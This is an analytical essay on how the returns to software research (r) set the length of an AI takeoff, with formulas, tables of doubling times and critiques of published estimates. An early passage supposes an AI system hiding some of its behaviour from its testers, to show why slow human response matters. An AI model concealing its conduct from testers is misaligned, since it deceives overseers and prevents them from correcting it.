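# How the length of an AI takeoff depends on the returns to software research

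## What the returns to software research measure, and why one is the dividing line

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that this period could be short. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Estimates of its speed and extent still differ widely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) mentions Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 found a takeoff of days or weeks plausible, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who in 2025 doubted that software alone could carry an explosion past a single tenfold gain. In current models, the speed and extent depend heavily on one number, the returns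 to software research, written r.

The length of a takeoff matters because people need time to respond to problems. Suppose a company's newest system hides some of what it does from its testers. Somebody has to notice, convince colleagues that the evidence is real, find the cause, and then retrain or withdraw the system. That might take two months whatever the pace of AI research. If AI advances by several generations in that time, the company will already have replaced the system, perhaps with successors that the faulty one helped to build.

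The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a fast loop would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. He adds that bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware, and that progress on software alone would quickly make such tracking out of date.

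### The feedback loop

In this literature, software means everything that improves AI other than more computing hardware, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do all the work of human researchers at an AI company. From then on, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster or cleverer ones, and they improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from this feedback loop alone, with no growth in hardware or in human researchers. Fixed hardware is a conservative assumption, since companies would presumably keep buying chips, but it isolates the part of AI progress that doesn't depend on making more of them.

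Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Forethought illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two of them need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time while the work triples, so progress slows. If the work instead grows by only half at each step, from two papers to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Nobody expects that to happen, because physical limits would intervene at some point.

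Ideas get harder to find in both versions, so each doubling takes more work than the last. The workforce also doubles each time, and the versions differ in whether the work required grows faster or slower than the workforce.

### The law of motion

Davidson and Houlden put the loop into three lines (leaving out some constants that only set units):

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L is proportional to S

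The symbols are easier to keep apart with a homely parallel, such as a bakery's test kitchen where cooks try to improve the bread.

| Symbol | In AI research | In the test kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | Level of software: how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do | How good the recipes are |
| dS/dt | Improvement in software per unit of time | Improvement in the recipes per week |
| L | Research labour, all of it now from AI systems | The cooks |
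| C | Experimental compute: computing power for testing ideas | The ovens |
| R | Research input: labour and compute combined | Useful baking trials |
| α (between 0 and 1) | How much extra labour helps when compute stays the same | How many more trials twice the cooks manage with the same ovens |
| λ (at most 1) | The loss from working in parallel | Two cooks try the same idea on the same morning |
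| β (above 0) | The difficulty exponent: how quickly improvements get harder to find | Adding salt was easy; the fiftieth refinement takes months |
| a | A constant that sets the overall pace | How brisk the kitchen was to begin with |

The third line of the model is strange. It assumes that every improvement in AI software adds AI researchers at no extra cost, but never adds computing hardware.

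A doubling of S is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. This is straightforward to count when the software just needs less compute to run. When the software gets smarter, someone has to decide how many extra copies the added skill is worth, and Davidson and Houlden call their conversion speculative. Ord says that a model in which AI only becomes more efficient describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

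The threshold takes only a little algebra. Hold C constant and put L = S into the second line. R is then proportional to S^α, so R^λ is proportional to S^(λα), and the first line becomes

dS/dt = k · S^(λα) · S^(1−β)

where k gathers up everything that stays constant. Dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt)/S = k · S^(λα−β)

The product λα is the parallel-research exponent, p. It gives the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the research labour working at once doubles and compute does not. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, make p equal to 0.3, so that twice the labour raises the pace by about 23%. The returns to software research are then

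r = p/β

If r is above one, then p exceeds β, so the exponent on S is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is exactly one, the exponent is zero and software grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below one, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls as software improves.

The acceleration exponent is ε = p − β, which also equals p(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of software takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, and the time to any fixed goal is the sum of these doubling times. If p is 0.3 and β is 0.12, r is 2.5 and each doubling takes about 12% less time than the last, so the pace doubles after five or six doublings of software. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

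We can also read r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is more useful for measurement. If a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far and the next 1,000 would double its software twice, r is 2. The two readings agree when research labour grows at a steady rate, because software growth then settles at p/β times the growth of labour. The second reading applies to human researchers as well as machines, so people can try to estimate r from the record of human research before any automation has happened. In the toy case, where p is one, r is about 0.63 for the workload that triples and about 1.7 for the one that grows by half.

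Whether r is above or below one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but progress that is slowing down can still be fast. Forethought works through a case with r at 0.7, a first doubling that takes a month, and no loss from parallel work. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, starting from systems that can already do all of AI research.

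An r of exactly one seems unlikely, since there is no reason for p and β to match. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep progress near steady exponential growth by adding barriers whenever it seems too fast and removing them whenever it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### Where the equation comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to model how human researchers produce ideas in an economy, and the evidence for a positive β is strong. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found research effort rising and research productivity falling across industries, products and firms. Keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the number of researchers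 is fixed, a positive β makes the growth rate of technology keep falling. Jones argued that growth had been sustained because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, kept growing.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applies the same equation to AI systems that do their own research. It replaces the human workforce with the efficiency of the AI multiplied by the stock of chips, which changes the condition for runaway growth. With a fixed workforce, growth could run away only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as knowledge grew. Once new ideas also add researchers, growth can run away even if ideas get harder to find, as long as they do so slowly enough. Epoch AI states the condition as λ/β above one, a ratio that Bloom and colleagues had called the returns to research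 effort.

The institute cautions that the simple version of this result treats thinking as the only input to research. It therefore overstates the case for runaway growth if experiments also matter and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they need. Davidson and Houlden include C and α to address this problem. For the same λ and β, their r is λ/β multiplied by α, which makes it smaller. Their formula also fixes how easily labour can replace scarce compute (in economists' terms, an elasticity of substitution of one), which they flag as an important assumption. The equation has proved useful for describing human research, in which discoveries do not directly add researchers, so applying it to the loop is an extrapolation.

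### Where the window begins and ends

The window is the time from the full automation of AI research to a million-fold gain in software, which is 20 doublings.

The starting point is imprecise, because a company could automate its research with AI systems barely better than its staff or with a million far better ones. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labour. Software progress then speeds up by some factor, called the initial speed-up, and r determines only how the pace changes afterwards.

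The end point relies on a guess by Ryan Greenblatt in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Effective compute counts a software gain as the extra computing power that would have matched it under the old methods. He estimates that a million-fold rise in effective compute would give about 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and markedly more skilled. As Davidson and Houlden retell it, 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would become 30 million "superintelligent" ones at 120 times human speed. Greenblatt suspects that people could not control such systems without help from trusted AI much better than today's.

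He also rightly warns that the post is more speculative and confusing than his usual work. His figure for skill, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold gain, rests partly on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take. Extrapolating it to several standard deviations beyond the best people goes far beyond that evidence.

The units also differ, because Greenblatt's million is in effective compute, whereas S counts research work. Davidson and Houlden treat one doubling of training efficiency as roughly two doublings of S, so a million-fold gain in S is only about a thousand-fold gain in effective compute. At Greenblatt's rates, that would give about 30 times as many copies, twice the speed and about half the gain in skill that a million-fold gain in effective compute would give. Calling the result at the end of the window "superintelligence"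 is therefore a convention rather than a finding. The definition guarantees only that the same chips do a million times as much research work as at the start. A dangerous capability could appear well before that point or some time after it.

### Two meanings of r

Ord uses the same symbol, r, for a different quantity that also has a threshold at one. He starts from the general growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is the capability or efficiency of the AI, and substitutes AI labour into Jones's model, which gives r = 1 + λ − β. His version has no separate term for experimental compute, so his λ plays the role of p.

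Both measures have the same threshold, because 1 + p − β exceeds one exactly when p exceeds β, which is also when p/β exceeds one. But their sizes differ, so with p at 0.3 and β at 0.12, the ratio is 2.5 and Ord's r is 1.18. As a ratio, an r of 2 is unremarkable, since it only means that β is half of p. In Ord's sense, an r of 2 would require λ to exceed β by one. Since λ is at most one, β would have to be zero, which means software improvements would never get harder to find.

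Ord's r is 1 + ε, so it shows how sharply growth speeds up or slows down, while the ratio p/β shows only which of the two happens. If p is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last. If both are a third as large, the ratio is still 2, but each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last.

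## Theory: how the time to a fixed goal changes as returns cross one

The length of the window depends on r, on p and on how long the first doubling of software takes. Write D0 for the length of that first doubling, n for the number of doublings needed to reach the goal, and q for the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, which is 2^(−ε). The doublings then take D0, D0·q, D0·q² and so on, so the total time is

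T = D0 · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1))

Multiply both sides by q, subtract the result from the original, and nearly every term cancels. That leaves T − qT = D0 − D0·q^n, so

T = D0 · (1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

When r is exactly one, q is also one and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. But the sum is still n copies of D0, so T = n·D0.

If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, then ε is 0.05 and each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. Since q^20 is exactly one half, the bracketed sum is 14.7, so the 20 doublings in a million-fold gain take as long as 14.7 doublings at the starting pace.

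Davidson and Houlden calculate the length of the first doubling, D0, by dividing a recent doubling time for software by the initial speed-up. Epoch AI had estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They cut this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three, because S counts research work and more efficient training also yields more capable systems. Their median initial speed-up is 8, which makes the first doubling 0.375 months, or about 11 days. These steps are rough, but the time to a fixed goal is proportional to D0, so an error in D0 changes that time by the same factor.

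Ord writes the time to reach a given level as an integral, in which each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed of progress at that level. If dS/dt is proportional to S^(1+ε), the integral from 1 to 2^n gives exactly the same total as the formula, as long as D0 is the time the first doubling really takes. Davidson and Houlden instead base D0 on the growth rate at the start of the doubling, which ignores any change of pace during it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the model reaches infinity after 19.0 months if the first doubling really takes 4.5 months, and after 16.7 months if 4.5 months is only what the starting growth rate implies. For a million-fold gain with p at 0.3 and r anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, the choice of definition for D0 changes the answer by less than 20%, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

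### What changes abruptly at one

If q is below one, q^n shrinks towards zero as n grows and the total time approaches D0/(1 − q), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If q is one or more, the total time grows without limit. The model therefore reaches infinity on a definite date if r is 1.001, but never reaches it if r is 0.999. When r is below one, software still grows forever, but only as a power of time. With r at 0.8 and p at 0.3, the power is about 13. This growth is slower than an exponential in the long run, but it would not feel slow at the start.

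The time to a finite goal has no such jump. It is a sum of n terms that each change smoothly with r, so the sum does too. With p at 0.3 and a first doubling of 0.375 months, the million-fold gain takes 7.65 months when r is 0.99 and 7.36 months when r is 1.01, a difference of nine days. If both paths could continue, only the one with r at 1.01 would reach infinity, after about 15 years. But by year ten even the slower path would have gone through about 245 doublings, a gain of roughly 10^74, so the model would have stopped describing anything real long before the paths diverged widely.

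Ord compares the infinities in these models to singularities in physics, which mark where some new process must take over. He adds that a model can still be useful over a finite range. A curve that heads for infinity may fit the data better than an exponential across many orders of magnitude before it fails. I. J. Good's argument does not depend on growth becoming infinite either, and people would live through only the finite part.

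Li and colleagues checked whether the threshold depends on progress being smooth. In their version, improvements arrive at random moments, at a rate that rises or falls as software improves, and each one multiplies the level of software. This randomness changes only the date at which the process reaches infinity. The threshold stays at one, so the process is certain to reach infinity if r is above one and never does if r is one or below.

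They also found that if we know r is above one but not by how much, and values very close to one are possible, the average time to infinity is infinite. In their illustration, r has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.73 and 2.09, and the starting doubling time is 4.5 months. Among the cases with r above one, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. Those long times come from values of r just above one, which make the average infinite.

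This problem doesn't arise when the goal is finite. For a million-fold gain, values of r close to one give windows close to 20 times the length of the first doubling, which is unremarkable. The infinite average, like the threshold, appears only when the end point is the mathematical singularity, so anyone who quotes an expected "time to the singularity" from a model like this should say which end point they mean.

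### The window for different values of r

Davidson and Houlden consider values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. The following times are for the million-fold gain, assuming no effective limit on software, a p of 0.3 and a first doubling that takes 0.375 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the 20th doubling | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 12 years | 44 years |
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 5.2 months | 38 months |
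| 0.8 | 5% longer | 1 month | 13 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 11 days | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6 days | 5.5 months |
| 2.0 | 10% shorter | 1.6 days | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 16 hours | 2.6 months |
| Unlimited | 19% shorter | 5 hours | 2.0 months |

Lowering r below one lengthens the window much more than raising it by the same amount shortens it. Going from 1.0 to 0.6 adds about 30 months, while going from 1.0 to 1.4 shortens the window by three. The effect is also lopsided in ratios. Halving r from one multiplies the window by almost 14, while doubling it divides the window by a little over two.

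The acceleration exponent, p(1 − 1/r), is part of the reason. The expression in brackets rises only from zero towards one as r rises from one towards infinity, but it falls to −1.5 when r is 0.4 and keeps falling without limit as r approaches zero.

The rest comes from which doublings take up the time. When progress accelerates, most of the time goes to the early doublings, and the first one takes 11 days whatever r is. At an r of 3.6, the first five doublings take more than half the total time, so making the later ones even faster hardly shortens it. When progress slows, the late doublings take most of the time. At an r of 0.4, the last five account for almost four-fifths of the 44 years.

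Given these values of p and D0, someone who knew only that r is above one could conclude that the window would last between 2 and 7.5 months. If they knew only that r is below one, they could conclude that it would last at least 7.5 months, but could not set an upper limit.

It also means that we can't get the average window by putting the average r into the formula. If r is equally likely to be 0.6 or 2.0, the window is equally likely to be 38 or 3.3 months, and the average is about 21 months. The average r is 1.3, for which the formula gives less than five months.

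An intelligence explosion with r below one eventually "fizzles", as people sometimes say, but progress can still be fast throughout the first year. With r at 0.8, software improves a million-fold in 13 months. Progress starts out eight times as fast as before automation and slows by a factor of 2.8 over that window, so at the end it's still almost three times as fast as when people did the research. Any r above about 0.82 brings the window under a year.

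An r of 0.6 comes closer to a fizzle. Progress falls back to its pre-automation speed after 15 doublings, about a year and a half in, but by then software has already improved by a factor of more than 30,000. The last five doublings take more than half of the window.

The 44 years at r of 0.4 look too long as a forecast because the model holds the numbers of researchers and chips fixed. Both were growing during the recent period of one doubling every three months, a pace that would give a million-fold gain in five years. The model therefore implies that progress would be much slower with full automation than with none, and it implies some slowdown for any r below about 0.55. In reality, companies would keep buying chips, so the top of the table shows only that software feedback alone would not produce a million-fold gain soon.

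### How near one is near

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the returns to improvements in AI efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and describes efficiency progress as "on the knife-edge". In his model, a software intelligence explosion also requires AI systems to take over the remaining research tasks fast enough, and one happens in 49% of his simulations.

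A figure like 49% describes a coin toss between two very different futures only if r turns out to be far from one. Over n doublings, the pace of progress changes by a factor of 2^(nε), so the threshold makes little difference to the window while nε is small. With 20 doublings and p at 0.3, any r between about 0.86 and 1.2 changes the pace by at most a factor of two. The window is 10.6 months at the lower end of that range and 5.5 months at the upper end. In the model, progress dies away in the first case and explodes in the second, but a company trying to test and correct its systems would face much the same problem in both.

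But the time varies widely across Tadepalli's interval for r. With the same p and first doubling, the formula gives about 17 years when r is 0.45, 6.6 months at his central value of 1.07, and about three months at 2.52. These results only illustrate the scale, because the formula is a simpler model than his and assumes that research is already fully automated. Still, the probability that r exceeds one leaves out most of what we'd want to know about the time available. Two forecasters could both report a 50% chance of an explosion even if one thinks r is either 0.95 or 1.05 and the other thinks it is either 0.4 or 3.6.

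### More distant goals

Differences in pace build up over more doublings when the goal is more distant. Ten doublings are about a thousand-fold gain in software, and 40 doublings are about a trillion-fold gain.

| r | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 months | 44 years | 22,000 years |
| 0.6 | 7.6 months | 38 months | 54 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 13 months | 4.1 years |
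| 1.0 | 3.8 months | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 5.5 months | 8.3 months |
| 2.0 | 2.5 months | 3.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 3.6 | 2.1 months | 2.6 months | 2.7 months |

Between r of 0.4 and r of 3.6, the slowest and fastest times differ by a factor of about 11 for ten doublings, 200 for 20 doublings and 100,000 for 40. Even between 0.8 and 1.2 the factor grows from 1.5 to 2.3 to 6. Most of the growth happens below one. At r of 3.6, the second 20 doublings take less than four days in total, since by then each takes less than 16 hours. (Whether anything could really retrain and test an AI system that fast is a separate matter.)

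When r is close to one and p is 0.3, each 0.01 increase in r shortens the time to n doublings by about (n − 1)/10 percent, which is about 2% for 20 doublings and 4% for 40.

The 40 doublings of S in the last column are a trillion-fold increase, but they correspond to the million-fold gain in effective compute that Greenblatt described, so they are less fanciful than they sound. This column is the most relevant one for someone who worries mainly about systems that capable, and r makes a large difference in it. People would have four years if r is 0.8 and about eight months if r is 1.2.

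The value of r matters much less for a dangerous capability that could arrive soon after automation. A 32-fold gain, or five doublings, takes 3.8 months at an r of 0.4 and 1.4 months at an r of 3.6. The feedback has little time to act over so few doublings, so the total time depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes.

### Why weeks need more than high returns

Suppose that r were unlimited, so that β was zero and improvements never got any harder to find. The acceleration exponent would then equal p, and the total time could not fall below about

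D0/(1 − 2^(−p))

The floor is the time that infinitely many doublings would take. With p at 0.3 and a first doubling of 0.375 months, it is two months, and stopping after 20 doublings takes only about a day less. The floor exists because doubling the research labour raises the pace by only 23% at this value of p, and easier discoveries cannot make up for so small a gain.

High returns alone are therefore not enough to produce a window of a few weeks. The most direct way to shorten it is a larger initial speed-up, because doubling the starting pace halves every duration. To bring the million-fold gain under 30 days with p at 0.3, the initial speed-up must be about 16 with unlimited r, 27 with r at 2.0 and 45 with r at 1.2. Davidson and Houlden's range for the speed-up is 2 to 32, which allows for a window of weeks only if the speed-up is near the top of the range and r is also high.

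A larger p also lowers the floor. With the same first doubling, the floor is 1.1 months when p is 0.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and about 23 days when p is one, where doubling the labour doubles the pace.

Raising p shortens the window when r is above one and lengthens it when r is below one. With r fixed, a higher p makes extra labour help more. But because β is p divided by r, it also raises β in the same proportion, so the difficulty of finding new improvements rises faster. The first effect is larger when r is above one. With r at 2.0, increasing p from 0.15 to 0.6 shortens the window from 4.8 months to 2.0. The second effect is larger when r is below one, and with r at 0.6 the same increase in p lengthens the window from 16 months to 25 years. When r is exactly one, the two effects cancel and p makes no difference.

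If we know r from history but are unsure about p, then a high p implies a high β, and slow progress when r is low. This is a little counterintuitive, because a high p means extra researchers are more useful, which would make progress faster if β stayed the same.

### The 17-month calculation

A prominent recent estimate shows how much depends on these other parameters. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

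They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. For simplicity they leave out limits on experimental compute, so λ plays the role of p. The ratio r is 1.39 and ε is 0.39, which means that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The pace rises tenfold once S^0.39 has reached ten, after about 8.5 doublings. They round up to nine, start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and get

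4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The arithmetic is right, and Li and colleagues reproduce it at 17.3 months. With the same numbers, they calculate a time to infinity of 19.0 months, so the model is within two months of breaking down when the pace has risen tenfold. Under the formula, the pace reaches tenfold at exactly 90% of the time to infinity for any r above one and any p.

This makes a tenfold pace an awkward goal for judging how long people would have. Although the goal is finite, the time to reach it still changes abruptly at r = 1, because the pace never rises tenfold if r is one or less, and takes a very long time to do so if r is barely above one. With r at 1.01, p at 0.3 and a first doubling of 0.375 months, the pace would take almost 14 years to rise tenfold, although software would improve a million-fold in the first seven and a half months. A reader who hears that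 there is "no tenfold acceleration" in such a case could easily underestimate how much had changed.

The result also depends heavily on p. The times below are for different values of p, with r fixed at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| p | Doublings until the pace has risen tenfold | Time until then | Time for a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 8.5 | 17 months | 19 months |
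| 1.0 | 12 | 23 months | 25 months |
| 0.6 | 20 | 37 months | 37 months |
| 0.3 | 40 | 6 years | 4.6 years |

With Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3 and the same returns, software takes about 40 doublings and six years to reach the pace of progress that Chan and colleagues get in 17 months. Software might reach its effective limit before then, in which case progress would never become that fast.

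An exponent of 1.40 is hard to defend as a description of extra labour. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace 2.6-fold, so each researcher would become more productive as colleagues were added. The exponent also exceeds one, the usual cap on λ, which Tadepalli keeps as well. The cap reflects the loss from working in parallel. Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the frictions that could slow an explosion, but the value they use implies that no effort is duplicated.

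The historical fit might overstate researchers' contribution. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew quickly over the same period, and that some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on it.

If λ is capped at one, keeping its ratio to β fixed is more reasonable than leaving β at 1.01, because the two exponents come from the same fit and a lower λ would normally go with a lower β. The fixed ratio gives the 23 months in the table. With β left at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the pace would slowly fall, which shows how fragile a claim of acceleration can be when it rests on two separately rounded exponents.

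The calculation is too cautious in another respect. Chan and colleagues use the recent doubling time of training efficiency, 4.5 months, which assumes that full automation brings no initial speed-up. Yet they estimate that a single leading company could run AI systems equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. If automation made progress eight times as fast from the start, their other numbers would imply ten times today's pace after about two weeks, because the pace would only need to rise by a further 25%.

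We could also put the larger workforce directly into their equation. With λ at 1.40, a thousand times as much labour would make software progress about 16,000 times as fast on the first day. With p at 0.3, it would make progress about eight times as fast, the initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden use. The first figure is absurd, which suggests that an exponent fitted to modest growth in human research should not be applied to a thousand-fold jump. The 17-month figure therefore combines a starting pace that is probably too slow with an acceleration that is probably too fast, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

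Even if every parameter were exactly right, 17 months would be an average. Li and colleagues show this for software that improves in random jumps, each of which doubles it. The time to infinity still averages 19 months, but in nine cases out of ten it falls between about 10 and 32 months. Most of that spread comes from the first few jumps, which take the longest to arrive, and it would be narrower if progress came in many small steps.

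## Theory: how limits on software and minimum training times change the picture

Software efficiency must have a limit, since no software will ever let a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. At this effective limit, further research achieves nothing, so r is zero. The formula for the window therefore can't be right to keep r constant however far software improves. If r starts above one, it must fall through one before software reaches the limit.

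### How r falls as software improves

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is N doublings away at the start, then after i doublings

r_i = r_0 · (1 − i/N)

and the next doubling takes 2^(p(1/r_i − 1)) times as long as the one just finished. They hold p constant, so the whole decline comes from β, which rises without bound as software nears the limit.

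Their median starting value of r is 1.2. To reach one, r must fall by 0.2, a sixth of its starting value, so it drops below one a sixth of the way to the limit. Their central estimate of the distance to the limit is 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training efficiency, which is about 73 doublings of S at two doublings of S for each doubling of training efficiency. Progress therefore accelerates for about 12 doublings of S and then slows.

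The acceleration is surprisingly weak. With p at 0.3, the pace peaks at only 27% above its starting value and returns to that value by the 25th doubling. This run still counts as a software intelligence explosion, but nearly all of its speed comes from the eightfold jump at the moment of automation.

The table compares windows under a constant r with windows under the declining rule, using the central estimate of the limit and the nearest limit that Davidson and Houlden consider. As before, p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes 0.375 months.

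| r at the start | r stays constant | Limit 11 orders of magnitude away | Limit 6 orders of magnitude away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 38 months | 68 months | 154 months |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 1.0 | 7.5 months | 9.2 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 6.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 2.0 | 3.3 months | 3.5 months | 3.7 months |
| 3.6 | 2.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.7 months |

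The limit lengthens the window most when r starts low. When r starts high, the limit barely changes the window, because the early doublings that take up most of it are over before r has fallen far.

The limit matters much more for more distant goals. A trillion-fold gain from a starting r of 1.2 takes 8.3 months if r stays constant and about 20 months if the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. If the limit is six orders of magnitude away, a trillion-fold gain reaches the limit, and the last doubling alone would take about 70,000 years in the model.

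The straight-line decline is a guess, which Davidson and Houlden say "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen while software is still far from the limit, because further gains need enormous experiments that no company can run. Or they might stay roughly constant until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, in which case the column for a constant r would be nearly correct.

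Data is one possible cause of an early fall. AI companies now improve their training data by refining text from the internet, paying human experts to demonstrate tasks, and building practice environments in which AI systems reproduce software that people wrote. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, these methods all draw on what people already know, so to improve beyond human level, AI systems would have to create better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, can already produce data of superhuman quality.

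### How far away the limit is

Davidson and Houlden reach their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in two steps, the first up to the level of human learning and the second beyond it. For the first step, they estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and assume that the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 to train. The difference is four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six because both figures are uncertain.

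They then ask how far learning could improve on the human brain.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| No need to satisfy the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
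| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of internal states between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item rests on an analogy with language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. If the same ratio held for brains, an AI system could match a brain using 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

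Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. The upper figure was cut to ten because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Critics object that this range is too narrow. It's hard to see why a fundamentally better learning algorithm should be worth at most 30 times rather than 3,000, and the physical limits on computing barely constrain the answer. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a "massive remaining uncertainty". They also give a reason to doubt even their own range. Epoch AI found that training efficiency for the 2019 language model GPT-2 improved about 100-fold in three years, and it found no much larger gain elsewhere. But that figure measures how much less computing power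 is needed for the same ability, whereas their limit concerns how much more ability the same computing power can produce. Savings in computing power may well run out sooner.

The objection seems right to me as a matter of probability, though it matters less for the window than for how far an explosion could go. Even with no limit, a run starting from an r of 1.2 would take 5.5 months instead of 6.3. A limit closer than six orders of magnitude would change the window far more.

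### Whether growth can reach infinity at all

A ceiling on software rules out infinite growth directly. Ord shows that the infinity can disappear even if there is no ceiling.

He lets the AI's ability, A, grow by any rule dA/dt = f(A). Growth reaches a singularity if the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, is finite. For f(A) = A^(1+ε), growth is exponential when ε is zero, and the integral is finite for every positive ε. That's why the standard model has nothing between exponential growth and a singularity.

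Other functions do have a middle ground between exponential growth and reaching infinity in finite time. One example is dA/dt = A·log A. The growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. The time A takes to grow is the integral of 1/(A·log A). If we write u for log A, this becomes the integral of 1/u, which is log u and has no upper bound, so A never reaches infinity. If A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every month, A goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion after five months.

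Such growth could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord concedes that this is a narrow case, since duplicated effort or harder discoveries could easily lead to a different kind of growth. He thinks the case would hardly matter if feedback were continuous.

Feedback actually comes in rounds, because an AI system can't contribute to research until somebody has designed and trained it. Let A_n be the ability of the AI after n rounds, so that

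A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If rounds have a fixed length, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by that date, whatever f is. With f(A) = A², continuous feedback produces a singularity, while feedback in rounds produces growth like the sequence above.

Rounds could also get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, T_n, and proves that growth has a singularity exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and A_n grows without bound. If rounds take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

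The size of the improvement in each round hardly matters to this result. If generation times shrink as 1/n, there's no singularity even when each round multiplies A by 2^A. But if they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, adding just 1/n to A in each round is enough to produce one.

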